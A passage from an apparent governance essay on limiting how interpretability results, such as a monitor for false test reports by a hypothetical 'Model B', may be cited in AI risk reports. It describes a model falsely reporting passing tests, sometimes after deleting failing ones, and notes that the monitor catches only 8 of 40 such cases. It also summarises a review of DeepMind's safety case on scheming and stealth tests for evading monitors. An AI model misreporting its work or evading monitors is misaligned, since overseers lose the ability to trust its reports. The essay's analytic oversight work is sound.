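| Validity ends when | Anyone trains Model B further, gives it new tools or memory, or changes the autoencoder or threshold; or developers start using the feature to train or choose models |

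The sensitivity entry matters most for interpreting the result. If the 10,000 sessions had contained two false reports with the failing tests still in place, the monitor would have had a 1.6% chance of missing both (0.125²). If they had contained ten false reports that followed a deletion, it would have had about an 11% chance of missing all ten (0.8¹⁰). The result is therefore decent evidence against ordinary false reports, but much weaker evidence against those that take more effort to hide. Both calculations assume that real false reports are as easy to detect as staged ones and that the monitor's misses are independent.

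The 196 flags are about what false positives alone would produce, since 2% of 10,000 is 200. There may have been no false reports, but a handful would hardly have changed the total.

The author of a risk report could fairly write:

> We used a monitor to check a random sample of 10,000 staff coding sessions with version 2.1 and found no false test reports, but in staged sessions the monitor had flagged only 8 of 40 false reports that followed the deletion of a failing test, compared with 70 of 80 ordinary ones (B-2.1-017).

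The author could not fairly write:

> White-box monitoring of 10,000 sessions found no evidence that the model deceives its users.

Every part of this second sentence is defensible if taken literally. The monitor did read the model's activations, there were 10,000 sessions, and the team found no evidence of deception. But "white-box monitoring" suggests that the team searched the whole model, when it read only one feature. "Deceives" replaces a narrow question about test reports with a broad one about honesty, and "its users" will make most readers think of customers. The sentence also omits how often the monitor misses a false report.

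The fair sentence is longer and less reassuring, and an editor would want to shorten it. If that is necessary, the author should leave out the number of sessions and keep the two detection rates.

Even the fair sentence uses the result for something other than choosing sessions to check. The sentence is acceptable as a description because the author doesn't conclude from it that the release is safe. If the author did draw that conclusion, the label would no longer be enough.

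### Earning a wider use

The team could start with a narrow label and widen it as evidence comes in, as with the FDA's limited and expanded contexts of use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks measure what a model does but not why, and that interpretability could become a form of evaluation in its own right if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Evidence for widening a label would have to show that the finding meets those three criteria.

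A claim is falsifiable if a specified test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if they can use it to correctly forecast behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every man in the data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, the neuron could represent either "man" or "doctor", and more data of the same kind can't show which. Researchers would need a sentence for which the two explanations make different predictions, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

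Lee and colleagues cite a similar case involving a safety feature, in which a refusal feature identified using chat-format text failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They also rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Probes do best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" for the rest. These ratings are brief judgements rather than measurements, but they match the evidence that probes are better tested as detectors.

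To extend the label on Model B to JavaScript, the team could predict that the monitor will flag at least 80% of ordinary false reports in 100 new staged sessions, and publish the result either way. That would make the claim falsifiable. To test reproducibility, the team could train a second autoencoder and check whether it contains a feature with similar detection rates. A predictive test would be harder, because the team would have to use the feature to name new tasks on which Model B is likely to give false reports, and then run Model B on them.

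In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose a more detailed scheme called TRUST, which has five tiers requiring progressively stronger independent evidence.

| Tier | Evidence required | What this could mean for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful and relevant to its users | The feature responds to false reports and not merely to any mention of failing tests |
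| 2. Epistemic grounding | Independent experts review the output, ideally blind and with negative controls | Engineers check a mixture of flagged and unflagged sessions without knowing which is which |
| 3. Shared understanding | Small changes don't alter the explanation, and everyone reads it the same way | Rewording a true report doesn't cause a flag, and managers know that a flag is not proof of lying |
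| 4. Transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | The team repeats the staged test in other languages and kinds of project |
| 5. Prospective validation | The method leads to new predictions or actions that succeed in the real world | The team correctly predicts which new tasks will produce false reports |

Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, all of which Yu helped develop. Iterative random forests, a technique for finding interactions between variables in biological data, gets the best grades and also inspired the scheme. It gets "robust" on the fifth tier partly because lab experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it suggested for a heart disease. The grade also rests on earlier publications that supported 80% of its top 20 interactions in fruit flies, which is encouraging, but those findings came before the method's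 predictions. A method that finds circuits in language models gets only "partial" on the first four tiers and "unaddressed" on the fifth.

A method can also do well on a higher tier without fully meeting the lower ones. One method is graded "robust" on the fifth tier but only partial on the four below it, so anyone who cites a grade should give all five.

For safety claims, the bigger problem is that the top tier rewards confirmed discoveries, which don't show how much a method overlooks. The fourth tier's tests with known answers could show that, but only if researchers count the misses. The mixed review in the second row of the table would also help, because it includes sessions the monitor didn't flag.

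When the company trains version 2.2, the old label no longer applies. The team can run the same staged scenarios again and issue a new label with the new rates. But if version 2.2 reports honestly in nearly all of them, the team will have too few false reports to measure how many the monitor misses. The model would probably be better, but a clean result from the monitor would be harder to interpret.

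## Whether labels change what people do

A label matters only if it changes what somebody writes or decides. The invented label on Model B's monitor, for example, rules out citing the monitor's result as evidence that the model is honest. An author who wants to be accurate could read the label and word the risk report to match. If the author ignored it, a reviewer could use it to object. The company could also forbid a release until someone independent had compared the report with the label, which would constrain even an author who didn't want to read it. Doctors, regulators and journals have tried versions of all three, and labels that only inform have the worst record.

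### Drug labels and what doctors prescribe

A drug's FDA-approved label limits what an American company may promote, but it only informs doctors, who may prescribe off-label. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used national data from 2001 to estimate how often doctors prescribed 160 common drugs off-label. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those, or roughly 15% of all uses, had little or no scientific support. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *One of every five medications*, only 4% of off-label psychiatric use had strong support.

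Doctors in Quebec must record the reason for every new prescription, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*, so researchers there had better data. Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 151,305 prescriptions for 46,021 patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. The off-label share is lower than Radley's, but the drugs, countries and years all differ, so the difference can't be attributed to the recording rule.

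The rate of adverse events was 54% higher for off-label prescriptions without strong evidence than for approved uses, after adjustment for other differences between patients. For off-label prescriptions with strong evidence, the rate was only 10% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treatments were not randomly assigned, but the result suggests judging a reuse by the evidence for it rather than by whether it departs from a label.

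Doctors often have good reasons to depart from a drug's label. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* calls off-label use crucial where no approved treatment exists, which is common for children and pregnant women because trials have tended to exclude them. But off-label use can also spread quickly and do harm. The epilepsy drug tiagabine was approved only as an addition to other treatment, and it caused seizures when doctors used it as the main treatment. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* reports that the off-label share of tiagabine use rose from 20% in 1998 to 94% in 2004.

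These studies can't show that labels have no effect, because none has a comparison group of doctors without labels. Many doctors may not know what the label covers. American doctors in a national survey (Chen, Wynia and colleagues, 2009) correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only a little more than half the time.

There is some evidence that binding rules work better. China's Physician Law, which took effect in March 2022, allows off-label prescribing only with supporting evidence and the patient's consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of inpatient off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in early 2021 to 9% in early 2022, while the outpatient share fell from 8% to 3%. This is weak evidence, because it is a before-and-after comparison in a single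 department and part of the second period came before the law took effect. Five Catalan hospitals required authorisation for each off-label use, but *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* excluded the requests that medical directors refused, so it doesn't show how much bad prescribing the requirement stopped.

### Tests marked "research use only"

Some laboratory tests carry a much blunter label: "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." These tests are exempt from most FDA controls because they are meant only for research. Clinical laboratories used them on patients anyway. Malone reports in *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* that often no FDA-cleared test existed, or the cleared one missed mutations that researchers had since found important.

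In a 2011 draft, the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling a test labeled for research use only to any customer they knew, or had reason to know, was using it for diagnosis. The draft received 55 sets of comments, and the final version omits this proposal, as FDA Law Blog's *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only* points out. Under the final version, FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), the agency judges what a test is for from all the circumstances of its sale, including advertising, sales visits and technical help. The label alone doesn't exempt a test from the rules for diagnostics, even if the customer has signed a promise to do only research.

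The FDA has since objected when a company's conduct didn't match its label. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports a warning letter to Agena Bioscience, which had shipped a research-only colon cancer panel to clinical laboratories. The law firm Mintz (2024), apparently discussing the same letter, adds that customer testimonials on the company's website described diagnostic use. Another law firm, Covington (2025), describes a similar March 2025 letter about a saliva test for the hormone cortisol. So a label can help a regulator even when the seller ignores it, but a few letters don't show how many research-only tests laboratories still use on patients.

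The FDA has less control over the laboratories themselves. In 2024 it issued a rule that treated tests developed by a laboratory as medical devices. A federal court struck the rule down, and AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) records its withdrawal in September 2025. AABB, which represents blood banks and similar services, had opposed the rule as a burden on laboratories and a threat to patient care. The withdrawal restored what the trade magazine CLP calls enforcement discretion, which in practice means the agency mostly leaves such tests alone. A label on an interpretability tool could have the same weakness if it restricted the researchers who publish the tool but not the developer that cites its results.

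If a manufacturer helps a clinical laboratory check how well a research test performs on patients, the FDA counts this as evidence that the manufacturer intended clinical use. AI developers should not copy this practice. It is a reasonable way to catch disguised marketing, but it discourages the people who know the test best from finding out what it misses. A developer measuring the sensitivity of a deception probe should ask the people who built it for help first.

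### Checklists and model cards

Medical journals have tried to improve papers with reporting guidelines, which list what authors should disclose. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared journals that endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, with journals that didn't. Papers in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Endorsing journals may have been better to begin with.

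A randomised trial avoided that problem. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) randomly chose some of the animal studies submitted to one journal and asked the researchers to complete a checklist. No published paper in either group complied fully, and only one item, on how the animals were kept, clearly improved. Nature's journals went further and had editors enforce a checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) found that the share of their papers meeting four basic criteria rose from zero to about one in six, with almost no change at other publishers.

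In AI, the nearest equivalent is the model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, training and limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Roughly three quarters had something in the section on training, but only about one in six had anything on limitations. Most of these cards came from volunteers and small teams, so the figures may not apply to large developers. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large developers on what they disclose, reports an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may be because the researchers changed the questions.

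Completeness is also easier to count than changes in readers' decisions, which none of these studies measured. A limitations section can be full and still omit the most important limitation.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A reviewer can object even if no rule requires anyone to respond. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth matching that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model fell short.

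*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on this argument. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They didn't put numbers on these likelihoods because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

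| Evidence in the safety case | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|
| Two stealth tests, on covering tracks and on evading a monitor | Accepted as meaningful evidence |
| A stealth test of long-term strategy | Limited value, because a model could fail through poor planning |
| Two other stealth tests, on patterns of oversight and on influencing human decisions | Largely discounted. One appendix calls them weak evidence for the claim, another weak evidence against it. |
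| Eleven tests of situational awareness | Informative about a narrow behaviour, but nine test the same ability, so there are really about three |

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They proposed a weaker claim about stealth, that failing the tests is evidence that a model lacks some core skills for acting covertly, but not decisive evidence that it couldn't scheme once deployed. This is the shift described earlier, from asking how a model did on a test to asking what it can do.

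The reviewers also objected to the headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of DeepMind's paper discusses harm through scheming, and its abstract says "almost certainly incapable", so the headline is broader and more certain. The reviewers understood the breadth to be intentional and to rest on the assumption that human oversight would stop other kinds of harm. The diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" to support that assumption, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

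One of their two main examples of severe harm without stealth is weak. It is a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, well below the $1 billion threshold they set for severe harm. The other, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, does meet it. They also note that high-risk industries typically aim for failure rates of around one in a billion. Showing a rate that low by testing alone would take about three billion independent tests without a failure, so no AI developer could meet that standard with the kind of evidence DeepMind used.

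DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers judged what may have been research by the standards for a deployment decision. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the safety case was research or a justification for deployment, even after reading the model card that cites it, and one sentence from DeepMind would have made this clear. They recommend that developers state whether a safety case is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or an exploratory contribution, and which decision it supports.

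They also criticise DeepMind for relying on behaviour and not using interpretability to look for abilities the model hadn't shown. The criticism is reasonable, but it pressures developers to add white-box findings to their safety cases before anyone knows how often the tools miss what developers are looking for.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can spot an overextended claim when a developer publishes its argument in detail, but much weaker evidence that spotting one changes anything. The review came out almost a year after the safety case, too late to affect the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reviewers can also miss qualifiers, as METR did when it repeated Anthropic's claim about "interpretability investigations" without the word "exploratory".

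### Who has to check the claim

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban is the closest the act comes to requiring that claims match their evidence, but it probably wouldn't cover most context-of-use creep, in which each sentence is true and the author believes the conclusion. The act doesn't require an independent review of the reasoning before a release.

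Developers that sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take on more obligations. They agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering a model's risks acceptable, and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In many cases they also need independent evaluators to test the model. The AI Office can question the justification, but the evaluators' job is to test the model, which they can do well without reading the justification that cites their results.

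A developer's promise to work with outside evaluators has the same gap unless it covers the developer's claims about the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic has gone further than most by letting METR review its risk reports. To close the gap, a developer could also ask the evaluator to check whether each conclusion in the risk report follows from the evidence cited for it. The evaluator would need the underlying results and enough time before the release for a negative answer to make a difference.

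### Objections to labelling

Most of the work of labeling a result is in the measurements. Writing down that a monitor caught 8 of 40 false reports takes a minute, but staging the 40 reports may take weeks. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. The work is easier to justify if the amount required depends on how the result will be used. A team that only wants to choose transcripts to read could just write "exploratory, misses not measured". People who want to cite the result as a reason to trust a model would have to do the full work, because they need the measurements.

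Researchers might also respond by publishing less. Barrett and colleagues worry that criticism of a published safety case could discourage developers from sharing the next one. Research-only tests give some reason for concern. Malone quotes a consultant who says that cautious companies trained their sales staff in exactly what not to say. A developer could likewise leave tentative findings out of its system card, and outsiders would know less. A short exploratory label should therefore be enough for publication, and reviewers shouldn't treat it as an admission of poor work. Anthropic shouldn't come off worse than companies that disclosed less.

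Labels can turn into boilerplate too. The research-only label has the same wording on every test, so readers learn nothing from it about any particular test. Detection rates are harder to copy from one label to the next, because each rate needs a source and a reviewer can ask to see the cases. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for signs that people inside the company use a safety case to understand the risks and don't treat it as a "compliance deliverable". A simple sign would be a decision that changed because of a label.

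The most worrying possibility is that a label makes a weak result look official. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models that had sparse ones or none, downloads rose somewhat. The cards may have been helpful, but the rise also suggests that documentation attracts users whatever limits it describes. Experts can also overrule a label. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* examined 605 recommendations. The guideline writers had formally graded the evidence for only 140 of them, and 37 of the 45 strong recommendations in that group relied on evidence in the two lowest grades. Strong advice on weak evidence is sometimes right, for instance when a child may die without treatment, but the low grades clearly did not prevent strong recommendations. A label on an interpretability finding should therefore have no overall score or seal of approval.

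### Registering a test before citing the result

A developer could go beyond labels and require a registered confirmatory test before anyone cites an interpretability finding to support a conclusion in a risk report. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly calls on researchers, in its research agenda, to validate internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics.

Leading medical journals adopted such a rule in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that hadn't been registered in a public database. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that registrations in the main American database rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year, a faster change than any label in this section produced. But Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) later examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been adequately registered. Of the 147 that had,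 31% reported a different main outcome from the one registered. The journals required registration, but often nobody compared the paper with it.

An AI developer could register a test through a fairly simple procedure. Before running the test, the team would send an outside evaluator the exact sentence it hopes to write, the version of the model, the known cases it will use, the threshold, and the result that would count as failure. It would then have to report the outcome either way and list every test it had registered for that model, since a team that registers ten tests and cites only the best one is again selecting its best result from many. The registration could stay confidential until the release, which would address most worries about trade secrets.

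The rule would exclude many findings, because there are few known cases of strategic deception to test on. Useful clues wouldn't be lost, since developers could still publish them as exploratory and investigate them, but developers couldn't count them as reasons to think a model is safe. The rule shouldn't apply to findings that suggest a model is dangerous. A possible sign of deception is worth acting on before anyone has confirmed it, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than missing real deception.

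| Approach | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each result | Honest misreadings | Anyone can ignore it |
| A registered test before citation | Presenting an exploratory finding as assurance | Needs known cases, and someone to compare the claim with the registration |
| Outside review of the argument | Conclusions broader than their evidence | Slow, and the developer can disregard it unless the release has to wait |
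| Writing the risk conclusion a second time without the interpretability evidence | Hidden reliance on that evidence | Doesn't test whether the evidence is any good |

The last of these would take an afternoon, and a developer could start with its next risk report. If removing the interpretability evidence didn't change the report's conclusion, the developer could move that evidence to an appendix marked exploratory. If removing it weakened the conclusion, the developer would know which findings needed a registered test.
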